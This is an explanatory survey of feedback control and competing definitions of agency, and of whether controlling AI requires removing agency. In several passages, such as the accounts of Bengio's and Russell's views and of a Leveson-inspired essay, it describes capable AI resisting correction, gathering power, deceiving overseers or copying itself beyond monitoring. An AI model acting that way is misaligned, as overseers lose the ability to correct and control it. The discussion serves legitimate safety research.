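# What makes a system an agent, and whether safe control requires removing agency

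## Control loops, and the dispute about agency

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that can steer outcomes toward a goal. In engineering, control means keeping some part of the world near a target by measuring it and correcting it. Some researchers hold that people can control a machine to the extent that it lacks agency. Others reply that control fails because of late information, bad measurement and self-reinforcing corrections, all of which can occur without an agent. Both sides use the vocabulary of feedback control, most of which can be illustrated with a household thermostat.

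### The parts of a loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a controller measures a process, compares the reading with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* starts with the example of a house heated by a gas furnace. The house is the controlled process, which engineers often call the "plant", and the room temperature is the quantity to hold steady. The sensor is a thermometer inside the thermostat, and the target, or setpoint, is the number on the dial. The controller is the part of the thermostat that compares the reading with the setpoint and switches the furnace on or off. The furnace is the actuator, the part that can change the temperature. The disturbance is heat leaking through the walls and roof to the colder air outside, and wind and open doors add to it.

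In the chapter's example, the outside air stays at 50°F and the setpoint rises from 55°F to 65°F at 6 a.m. The furnace runs until the room is slightly warmer than 65°F, shuts off, and lights again when the room has cooled to slightly below 65°F, so the temperature keeps oscillating around the setpoint. This works without anyone forecasting the weather or calculating how fast the house loses heat.

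But the loop holds the thermostat's reading steady, and the householder may care about something else. With a fire near the thermostat, the living room can stay at 68°F while someone in the study shivers. One of the textbook's authors renovated a kitchen and ended up with new ovens on the other side of the thermostat's wall. Baking dinner on a cold day now leaves the study freezing, even though every component in the house works as its maker intended.

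### Feedback, gain and delay

The thermostat is a closed-loop controller because its sensor detects the results of its actions, and those results affect what it does next. An open-loop controller, such as a heater on a timer, acts without regard to results.

The same textbook puts numbers on the difference with a car's cruise control. Suppose that each degree of throttle adds 10 mph to the car's speed, and that each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph. To hold 65 mph, an open-loop cruise control opens the throttle 6.5 degrees and leaves it there. The car does exactly 65 on the flat, 60 on a 1% grade and 55 on a 2% grade. A closed-loop version reads the speedometer and opens the throttle 10 degrees for every mph of shortfall. Write *r* for the target speed, *y* for the actual speed and *w* for the grade in percent. The throttle angle is 10(*r* − *y*), so the speed is

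*y* = 10 × 10(*r* − *y*) − 5*w*, which gives *y* = (100*r* − 5*w*) / 101.

A 1% grade now slows the car by about 0.05 mph, where it used to slow it by 5 mph. But the car settles at about 64.4 mph even on flat road, because the throttle opens only when the car is below its set speed.

Gain is how strongly a controller reacts to a given error, here 10 degrees of throttle per mph. In this calculation, which ignores time, more gain always shrinks both of the remaining errors. Real cars, rooms and loudspeakers take time to respond, and with that delay a high gain can make a loop worse than no loop at all. For example, when the volume of a public-address system is too high, sound from the speakers enters the microphone, the amplifier makes it louder, the louder sound enters the microphone again, and the hall fills with a squeal.

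That squeal is positive feedback, in which a change comes back around the loop and adds to itself. The thermostat uses negative feedback, in which the loop pushes against a change. The terms describe the direction of the effect, not whether it is good. Negative feedback keeps most machines steady, and a vicious circle is usually positive feedback.

Delay can turn negative feedback into positive. A furnace keeps warming a room after the gas shuts off, and a thermometer registers the warmth late, so a crude thermostat that waits for the reading to reach the setpoint will overshoot. Better thermostats switch early to allow for the lag. If a correction is both strong and late, it can arrive after the error has reversed and push the process further from the target. Engineers can calculate how much gain a loop with a given delay can have and remain stable.

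Leaving the loop open is not a safe default either, because some processes are unstable by themselves. The textbook's example is the Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over if its controller shuts down. Switching a machine off is therefore a poor remedy when someone is riding it, though it works well for a runaway furnace.

### The machine loop and the oversight loop

"Keeping a machine under control" can refer to two different loops, and an airliner on its landing approach has both. In the machine loop, a machine controls part of the world. The autopilot receives a radio signal that marks the correct descent path and moves the aircraft's control surfaces to follow that path. In the oversight loop, which surrounds the machine loop, people watch the machine and correct it. The pilots compare what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, and they can change the autopilot's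 settings or disconnect it and fly by hand.

| Part of the loop | Machine loop | Oversight loop |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | The aircraft | The autopilot and the aircraft together |
| Sensor | The landing-signal receiver and flight instruments | Cockpit displays and the view outside |
| Target | The marked descent path | A safe landing on the right runway |
| Controller | The autopilot's computer | The pilots |
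| Actuator | The control surfaces | The settings panel, the disconnect switch and the manual controls |
| Disturbance | Wind | Autopilot faults, false signals, wrong settings |

Safety can fail in either loop. If the landing signal is false, the autopilot will follow it accurately toward the wrong place, but the flight still ends well if the pilots notice and take over. The aircraft can also crash when the machine loop follows its settings exactly, if a pilot has entered the wrong setting, the displays hide the mistake, or the pilots notice it too late.

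Other control loops surround the cockpit. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on losing control of AI, takes its title and method from a book by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson. It treats company managers, regulators, courts and the public as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which must be able to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. A company that relies on logs to monitor its AI system can't tell what the system has done if someone falsifies them. A regulator with complete information may still have too few staff to analyse it, or may have come under the industry's influence. The outer loops are also slow, and the essay quotes Leveson's observation that safety standards can take years to write or change.

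### Turing's and Wiener's warnings

People were already worrying about how to oversee intelligent machines when few computers existed. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing said that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, he thought the species would feel greatly humbled. In another talk from about the same year, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as they do in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Scholars still disagree about how much of this he meant as a joke.

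Turing was the exception among the speakers in the 1951 BBC radio series. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes how the physicist Douglas Hartree opened the series, ten days before Turing's talk, by reassuring listeners that a computer carries out, literally and blindly, the instructions that a programmer has thought out for it.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, thought literal and blind obedience was a large part of the danger of automation. He made the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May. He began with a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it, and to that extent it had escaped his complete control.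 The program had no wish to escape; it adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board according to which games it had won. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) explains that Wiener's argument requires only known legal moves, a clear way of scoring them, and a player that can adjust its moves to score higher.

Wiener then pointed out that human action also depends on feedback, so the power to stop a machine is useless without the information that it needs stopping. He compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. A driver who senses a wall too slowly will hit it even if the brakes work. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped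 six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when a machine is too fast for people to interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

Both sides of the later dispute can cite this lecture in support. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, which is close to the case against building agents. His bottle factory supports the other side, because it has little or no intelligence and still ruins its owner through delay and a badly chosen target.

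### The two positions

On the first view, people can control machines to the extent that the machines lack agency. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue for this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and they attribute the gravest risks to its combination with superhuman skill. Nobody knows how to specify a goal without loopholes. A capable system pursuing a flawed goal would have reason to keep itself running and gather power, since both help with almost any goal, and human correction would be an obstacle. They propose building a system that explains and predicts but has no goals to defend. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats this proposal more formally. Agency need not be all or nothing on this view. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a range of designs,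 from bounded services to fully integrated agents, that trade autonomy, robustness and oversight against one another. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, gives the everyday example of a driverless taxi, which has to avoid a collision without consulting anyone. The autonomy that lets it do so reduces human oversight.

The second view is that control fails for reasons that have nothing to do with agency. A misplaced sensor, a late correction or too much gain will spoil a control loop whether or not the controller is an agent, and engineers dealt with these faults long before anyone built a machine that might count as one. Removing agency from one component does not fix them. This view can draw on the general principle in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of a whole system and that no disaster has a single root cause. The oversight loop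 can fail in the same ways as the machine loop, and giving the machine good goals does not make oversight faster. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that even if AI systems basically do what people intend, there will be strong economic pressure to let them run companies, which could operate much faster than companies run by people. Wiener had the same worry about mismatched time scales, but Schulman's version assumes that the problem of the machine's purpose has been solved.

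Few people hold either view in its pure form. The essay that draws on Leveson also says that AI is unlike other hazards because it can act on its overseers, by lobbying, deceiving them or copying itself to where they can't monitor it. On the other side, Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* agrees that a capable machine with a fixed objective will resist interference. But Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would keep the agent and make it uncertain about what people want, so that it has an incentive to let them switch it off.

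One option is to restrict feedback, which is easier to identify than agency. Gordon Worley (2024) proposes something like this in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. Worley would restrict AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that includes a human, because an open-loop AI needs someone to improve it, which gives that person a chance to exercise judgement. Jordan Reynolds objected that most advanced process manufacturing already runs on closed-loop AI control, some of it with neural networks that estimate the state of the plant. The objection is strongest if "modify its behaviour" covers any response to a sensor reading, and weaker if Worley means only systems that rewrite their own rules, so a regulator would have to specify which is meant. Most useful machines also need feedback. *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, an essay about AI systems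 that improve themselves, compares open-loop planning to driving with closed eyes, where small errors compound and the car soon crashes.

Feedback and agency are also hard to separate in principle. *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device that creates a feedback loop between itself and the world, and Russell's definition, an entity that perceives and acts, explicitly includes thermostats. If agency is defined this broadly, a policy of removing it would apply even to thermostats.

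## What counts as an agent

The idea that a device as simple as a thermostat can have a purpose is older than artificial intelligence. Its best-known statement is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Scientists of the time distrusted talk of purpose, or "teleology", because it seemed to require a goal in the future to cause actions in the present. Feedback avoids this problem because a machine can steer toward a target using only information about its current error. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as action that closes the gap between the current state and a goal.

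### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed studying any object, living or not, purely from the outside, by relating the changes it makes in its surroundings to the outside events that change it. They sorted behaviour using yes-or-no questions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it is controlled by negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct it along the way.

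They thought only some machines have a purpose in this sense. Casinos want a roulette wheel because its motion aims at nothing. A clock is useful to its owner, but its hands move toward no final condition. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies because it turns toward the ship and turns again if the ship moves. A thermostat also qualifies. A frog striking at a fly is a marginal case, because the strike is over before any signal from the fly could correct it.

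Some feedback systems also predict. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is about to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes a further order of prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. On this scheme, people, cats and torpedoes differ mainly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost every step. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that the paper he was criticising counted any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a perfectly still object behaves whenever the things around it move. A more lasting objection was to the idea that a goal has to be something in the surroundings. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, recounts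 Taylor's example of a knight searching for the Holy Grail, who would then have no goal, because there is no Grail. Even the torpedo aims at the destruction of the ship, which has not happened yet. Someone watching only the torpedo's path could not tell whether it was seeking the ship, the explosion or the sound of the propellers.

Taylor also brought up the compass needle, which swings back to north when pushed aside. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, agreed to call its motion purposeful. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thought the needle was a misleading example. The magnetic field alone determines where it settles, as the wind does for a weather vane. A feedback device has its own reference value, so the same reading can lead to opposite actions. At 62°F, a thermostat turns the furnace on if the dial is set to 65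 and leaves it off if the dial is set to 55.

A reference value inside the device also explains how a system can pursue a goal it never reaches, such as the Grail. In a house with an undersized furnace, a thermostat can pursue 65°F all winter even if the room never gets that warm. But an observer then has to look inside the device to find its goal, which the 1943 method excluded. Von Glasersfeld grants that users always set the goals of thermostats, automatic pilots and target-finding projectiles. Much of the later disagreement about agency is over whether a goal set by someone else is enough to make a system an agent.

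### Sensing, acting and predicting

Most students of AI learn a definition of an agent that does not mention goals. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Mathematically, an agent is a function that takes everything the system has sensed so far and returns an action. The function could be a two-row lookup table, so a thermostat qualifies. A pocket calculator also qualifies, since it senses key presses and acts by lighting up a display.

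Russell and Norvig mention the calculator, and remark that treating it as an agent does little to help anyone understand it. They offer the concept as a tool for analysing systems and do not claim that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They then distinguish several kinds of agent. A simple reflex agent responds only to what it senses now. A model-based agent keeps track of things it can't currently see, and a goal-based agent works out where its actions would lead before choosing one. A rational agent chooses whatever it expects to score best on a performance measure. That measure is a standard for judging the agent, and it can exist entirely in the designer's head, so the agent need not contain any representation of its purpose.

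The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked instead which way of predicting a system works best. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three. From the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one predicts that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven because it was designed to. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Hardly anyone can predict a chess computer's moves by tracing its circuits, but a decent player can predict that it will take an undefended queen. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires, in the only sense that matters, if this strategy predicts its behavior reliably and in detail.

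An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works on anything. In Dennett's own example, we can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but we already knew it wouldn't move. Crediting a thermostat with the belief that the room is too cold is slightly more useful, but anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict its behaviour just as well from the design stance. Agency is then a matter of degree, depending on how much attributing beliefs and desires to a system adds to other ways of predicting its behaviour.

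Dennett denied that agency is just a convenience for people who don't know enough physics. He imagined Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They could predict exactly how the broker's finger would move on the telephone. But they would miss a real pattern that the intentional stance picks out, which is that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares.

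### Four conditions and a frame

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde complained that definitions of this kind were too loose to guide research. They proposed that an agent must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interactions with its environment, and regulate that activity by norms. Their main example was a very simple cell. It builds the membrane that separates it from everything else, and things go well or badly for it depending on whether it survives. They did not restrict agency to living things, but a thermostat falls well short of their conditions because someone else made its casing and it is no better or worse off if the room is warm.

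In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a looser version of this account. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they study reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. They list four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its actions to its inputs to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a choice that the facts about the system do not settle. They call a full set of such choices a reference frame, and in their view a system is or is not an agent only relative to a reference frame.

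**The boundary.** "The thermostat" could mean the box on the wall, the box and the furnace, or the whole heating system including the house. The choice affects the 1943 classification, which counts an object's behaviour as passive if the object only controls energy that stays outside it. By that rule the box on the wall is passive, because the heat comes from gas burning in the basement, but the box and furnace together are active. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from Nan Jiang, in which a learning program is built on a neural network. The agent could be the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, with the earlier layers counting as part of the environment. Jiang proved that moving the boundary can change important quantities, including which policy is optimal. Moving the boundary can also change whether a safety proposal appears to have removed an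 agent.

**The source of action.** A bird's wingbeat starts with the bird, whereas the fall of a wall hit by a wrecking ball starts with the ball and its operator. A diagram of which variables cause which can make this distinction precise. Following a formal test by Zachary Kenton and others, Abel and colleagues point out that where an action starts depends on which variables the diagram includes. Suppose a diagram of a room with a thermostat includes only the room's temperature and the furnace. Cold then switches on the furnace, and the thermostat is just a link in the chain. If the diagram also includes the thermostat's switching rule, changing the rule changes the room's temperature, and the thermostat begins to look like a source. Adding the householder's hand on the dial moves the source again, to the householder.

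A thermostat that has jammed so that it always sets the room to 20°C can look as if it has the goal of keeping the room at 20°C, and a rock rolling downhill can look as if it has the goal of reaching the bottom. Abel and colleagues connect this to a standard result about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is maximising. If every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal, so behaviour alone can't rule out that a system has no goal. Researchers get a more useful answer by adding a principle, such as a preference for simpler rewards, and that principle is part of the frame.

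**Adaptation.** A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, so it adapts if any change of output in response to input counts as adaptation. It doesn't adapt if the rule itself has to change, because it does the same thing every time it is in the same state. Abel and colleagues make this point about policies in reinforcement learning. They cite an earlier theorem by Abel and others that every policy is adaptive under one definition of meaningful change and non-adaptive under another.

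The argument is philosophical. Abel and colleagues give no mathematical definition of a frame and no proof that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose between frames. They call the choices "arbitrary", but their examples don't show that. Velocity also depends on a reference frame, but the speed of a car relative to a tree is not arbitrary. Some frames suit a purpose better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's test could be used to pick the frame with the most predictive power. If agency depends on the frame, two engineers can agree about everything a product will do and still disagree about whether it is an agent. A law against building agents would have to specify which components, goals and kinds of adaptation count, or leave those decisions to whoever applied it.

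### Agency as a property of the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Brett Kagan works at Cortical Labs, which grows living neurons for computing, and he and his co-authors want a test that applies equally to neurons and silicon. They also distrust behavioural tests, because an imitation of an agent could pass them. They propose a necessary condition for agency based on how a system transforms its inputs.

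They describe three classes of system. A Class I system has no memory. Its output is its current input multiplied by some gain, plus noise. A Class II system has an internal state, so its output depends on past inputs as well, but the rule that combines them never changes. In a Class III system the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done. If *I* is the input, *R* the output, *T* the rule, *G* the way the rule changes and *ε* noise, a Class III system obeys

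*Rₜ* = *Tₜ*[*Iₜ*] + *εₜ*, and *Tₜ₊₁* = *G*(*Tₜ*, *Rₜ*).

Only Class III systems can be agents on this view, though belonging to Class III is not enough to make something one.

Kagan and colleagues simulated an example of each class. They used a thermostatic switch for Class I, a memristor for Class II, and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity for Class III. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. They gave each device a wave that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and measured its gain over a sliding window of about four seconds. The switch's gain stayed constant and the plain memristor's settled to a constant, while the self-adjusting memristor's rose markedly after about 30 seconds. In a separate test with a square wave, only the self-adjusting memristor's output lagged increasingly behind its input.

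The measurements separate the three devices cleanly, but it is harder to say which class a given machine belongs to. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I but list "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on and off, in Class II. In the simulation, a clock switches the gain regardless of the input, which makes the device more like a heater on a timer than a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat also has a small memory. It switches on and off at slightly different temperatures, and between them the furnace may be either on or off, depending on what happened just before. Kagan and colleagues treat this dependence on history as the mark of memory, so the household thermostat belongs in Class II.

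More fundamentally, the line between Class II and Class III depends on what one counts as the system's internal state. If the changing rule *T* is counted as part of that state, a larger but fixed rule updates it, and the Class III system becomes a Class II system with the same hardware. Abel and colleagues make the same point about adaptation. Engineers can measure which parts of a system change quickly and which change slowly, but someone still has to decide how slow a change must be to count as a change of rule. The hierarchy therefore gives engineers a useful measurement, but the classification still depends on the chosen frame.

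The demand that an agent's rules should change is also old. Nahas describes how the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry doubted in 1917, well before Wiener, that thermostats had purposes. A thermostat's response does restore the temperature, but Perry saw no reason to say that it occurs *in order to* restore it. He thought those words made sense only for an animal that learns by trying one method after another until something meets its standard of success, which a household thermostat does not do.

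Others would look for the missing condition for agency in what keeps a system in existence. Nahas draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. Jonas considered what happens when a servomechanism replaces a ship's pilot. The ship holds the same course, but the human pilot steers for the sake of other ends, which the servomechanism lacks. Those ends rest on the need of any living thing to keep doing something to stay alive.

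In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to turn this idea into a testable theory. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all tend to return to a stable pattern, so stability can't be what makes something an agent. The cell differs from the others because it has organisational closure, meaning that its processes produce the parts that make those processes possible. Enzymes wear out, and the cell replaces them using other enzymes, which it also has to replace. A thermostat's contacts wear out too, but a technician replaces them. The cell's repairs take time, and each new part must be ready before the old one fails.

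On this theory, closure gives a system autonomy, and the system is goal-directed when it acts to keep itself viable. It becomes an agent only when it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. A further capacity, open-endedness, lets it change the range of things it could do or become. López-Díaz and Gershenson would count a synthetic system as an agent if it regenerated itself, had norms that arose from doing so, and acted on what it anticipated, but they think that people can't yet build one.

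This theory answers frame-dependence better than the information-processing hierarchy does, at least for boundaries and goals. A cell makes its own membrane and dies if the membrane fails, whatever frame an observer prefers. Viruses are still a hard case. López-Díaz and Gershenson discuss how they lack autonomy in isolation but take part in agent-like processes inside a host, so whether a virus counts as an agent again depends on how much of its surroundings one includes. The theory also leaves out too much for anyone worried about controlling machines, because the fast, badly instructed machine that Wiener feared could do its damage even if people set its goal and maintained it.

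### Six ingredients and five machines

Since the definitions disagree, it helps to score machines on each ingredient separately. Feedback here means closed-loop feedback. A goal is a state or standard the system steers toward, whoever supplied it. A world model is an internal representation that lets the system work out things it isn't currently sensing. Planning means comparing possible courses of action before taking one. A system has persistence if it carries a goal and some memory forward, so that its current actions can serve later ones. Breadth of action is the range of things the system can affect.

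The table applies these to two familiar controllers and three AI systems. AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its policy network is a neural network that takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained one version to predict human experts' moves, then improved a copy by rewarding it for winning games. The chat model is a language model that receives one question, writes one answer and stops. The tool-using agent could contain the same language model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions, such as running a command or sending an email.

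| Ingredient | Thermostat | Autopilot | AlphaGo's policy network | Chat model answering one question | Tool-using AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Yes | Yes | Only between moves, through the board | Only from its own earlier words | Yes, from the result of each action |
| Goal | A temperature the householder chooses | A flight path the crew chooses | Imitating experts or winning, depending on training | A good answer, as training and the question define it | A task the user describes, plus any aims from training |
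| World model | None | Narrow: navigation and performance data | No explicit one | Broad, from training | Broad, plus whatever it finds out |
| Planning | None | Little: it follows a route | None: a separate program searches ahead | Some, if it reasons before answering | Yes, and it can revise the plan |
| Persistence | Years, with almost no memory | One flight | None between positions | None after the answer | As long as the scaffold runs, with notes and files |
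| Breadth of action | One switch | Control surfaces and engines | One stone on a 19-by-19 board | Any text, but a reader has to act on it | Whatever its tools and permissions allow |

This comparison does not produce a single ranking. The thermostat has more feedback and persistence than the chat model but far less knowledge. The last two columns can describe the same neural network with the same weights. The scaffold adds persistence, feedback from the world and a far wider range of action, so inspecting the network alone would not reveal whether its owner is running an agent.

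The next table applies the definitions to the same five machines. It omits the four-part definition from Abel and colleagues because its result for every machine depends on the frame. The label "Self-production" covers both the 2009 account of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde and the theory of López-Díaz and Gershenson, since they give the same results for these machines.

| What an agent must have | Thermostat | Autopilot | AlphaGo's policy network | Chat model answering one question | Tool-using AI agent |
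|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback toward a goal | Yes | Yes | Only over a whole game | No | Yes |
| Sensors and actuators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour that the intentional stance predicts best | Barely | Barely | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Rules that its own outputs change (a minimum condition) | No | Only in adaptive designs | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Self-production | No | No | No | No | No |

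The entries for the policy network depend on whether the unit of analysis is a single move or a whole game. When the network chooses a single move, it resembles the frog, since nothing corrects the choice once the computation has begun. Over a whole game, the opponent's replies keep changing the board and the network responds to each new position, forming a loop that tends toward a win.

The "unclear" entries have a similar cause. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, and a tool-using agent may also write notes that alter how it handles later tasks. Whether the rule changes therefore depends on what counts as the rule. The weights alone normally don't change during use, but the way the whole system, including its notes, responds to a new request can change many times in an afternoon.

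## Tests that separate agents from devices

Verbal definitions of agency leave hard cases to the judgment of whoever applies them, and AI companies still use different definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, a system that does tasks independently for its user, with Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A formal test at least requires its users to state in advance what data they need and what result would count as agency. Researchers at Google DeepMind have written or co-written three such tests, and they illustrate each with an example of something moving around a grid.

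### Which explanation predicts better

Dennett thought a system worth treating as an agent if that helps to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this into a calculation. It starts from a record of everything a system sensed and did, which an observer then tries to explain in two ways. If the system is a device, it follows a rule that links each input directly to an output. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the action that serves the goal best. The observer doesn't know which device or which agent it might be, so the calculation averages over a whole list of each. Orseau and colleagues call these averages mixtures. Write *M_d* for the probability that the device mixture gives to the recorded actions, and *M_g* for the probability that the agent mixture gives to them. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

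*P*(agent) = *M_g* / (*M_g* + *M_d*).

In their experiments, the system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right in a walled grid containing four balloons. An agent tries to reach one particular balloon, so there are four possible goals. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, so a device can be in 24 contexts, and there are about 280 trillion rules it could follow.

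Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the red balloon, and at every step exactly one move is best. The agent mixture gives each of the four goals a weight of 1/4. It also allows for mistakes, by supposing that the agent picks the best move with probability 1 − *ε*, where the error rate *ε* could be anything from 0 to 1. The average of (1 − *ε*)¹⁰ over all those rates is 1/11. Counting only the true goal, since the other three add very little,

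*M_g* = 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, or about 0.023.

The device mixture begins with all four moves equally likely in every context and learns from repetition. The first move in a new context has probability 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move when the context comes up again, the second has probability 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on. If the triangle simply moves right ten times across open floor, all ten moves happen in a single context, and

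*M_d* = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 6/1716, or about 0.0035.

*P*(agent) is then about 0.87. Now suppose the shortest route winds, so the triangle passes through five contexts twice each and makes the same move both times. Each context contributes 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10, so *M_d* falls to 0.00001 and *P*(agent) rises to about 0.9996. It rises because explaining the route as a device's behavior requires five separate habits, while explaining it as an agent's still requires only one goal.

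The test can mistake a simple device for an agent, because a marble rolling along a row toward a balloon would produce the same record as the straight route. For a straight run of *T* steps, the formulas make the agent explanation (*T* + 2)(*T* + 3)/24 times as likely as the device explanation. That ratio is 6.5 for ten steps and about 21 for twenty, so the marble would look more like an agent the further it rolled. This happens because this device mixture gives no extra prior probability to very simple rules such as "keep going".

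Orseau and colleagues' own paths give sensible results. The table shows how surprising each path is under each explanation, as the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the explanation with the lower number is better.

| Path of the triangle | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | *P*(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
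| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Toward the magenta balloon, then off to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The triangle that took a clumsy 66 steps to reach the blue balloon could still count as an agent, because reaching it at all was hard to explain without a goal. But the result for the triangle that changed course partway depended on which kinds of agent the observer considered. Orseau and colleagues had included agents that sometimes switch goals. Without them, the surprise on the agent explanation was 92.14, and the device explanation fit better. Similarly, the wall-follower could not have counted as an agent with the goal of avoiding walls, because the list of goals contained only balloons.

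One remedy is to put every computable device and every computable goal on the lists, and give more weight to those with shorter programs. The resulting mixtures are uncomputable. A device's program can also include a planner that works out the best action for any goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore lengthens the description by at most the fixed length of the planner, which makes agents and devices harder to tell apart. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But the test doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they would add a penalty on goals to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective because the observer chooses the size of these penalties.

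### Changing what actions do

A record of behaviour also can't show whether a system achieved a result on purpose or by luck. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so that even a designed plug couldn't reduce the flow more. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that the comparison of mixtures could class this rock as an agent, because it uses only the system's actual behaviour. They also point out that the comparison provides little evidence when a system makes only one choice between two options, since no goal could make so short a record simpler to describe.

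Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its choices came to have different effects, and they propose testing for this by experiment. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were made wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them.

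Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slides the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left.

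Intervening on a mechanism means changing a rule, such as the one that determines the mouse's position from its choice, for long enough that the mouse can find out and adjust. Picking the mouse up and putting it on the left would change its position once but leave that rule unchanged. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records whether the mouse's way of choosing changes in response.

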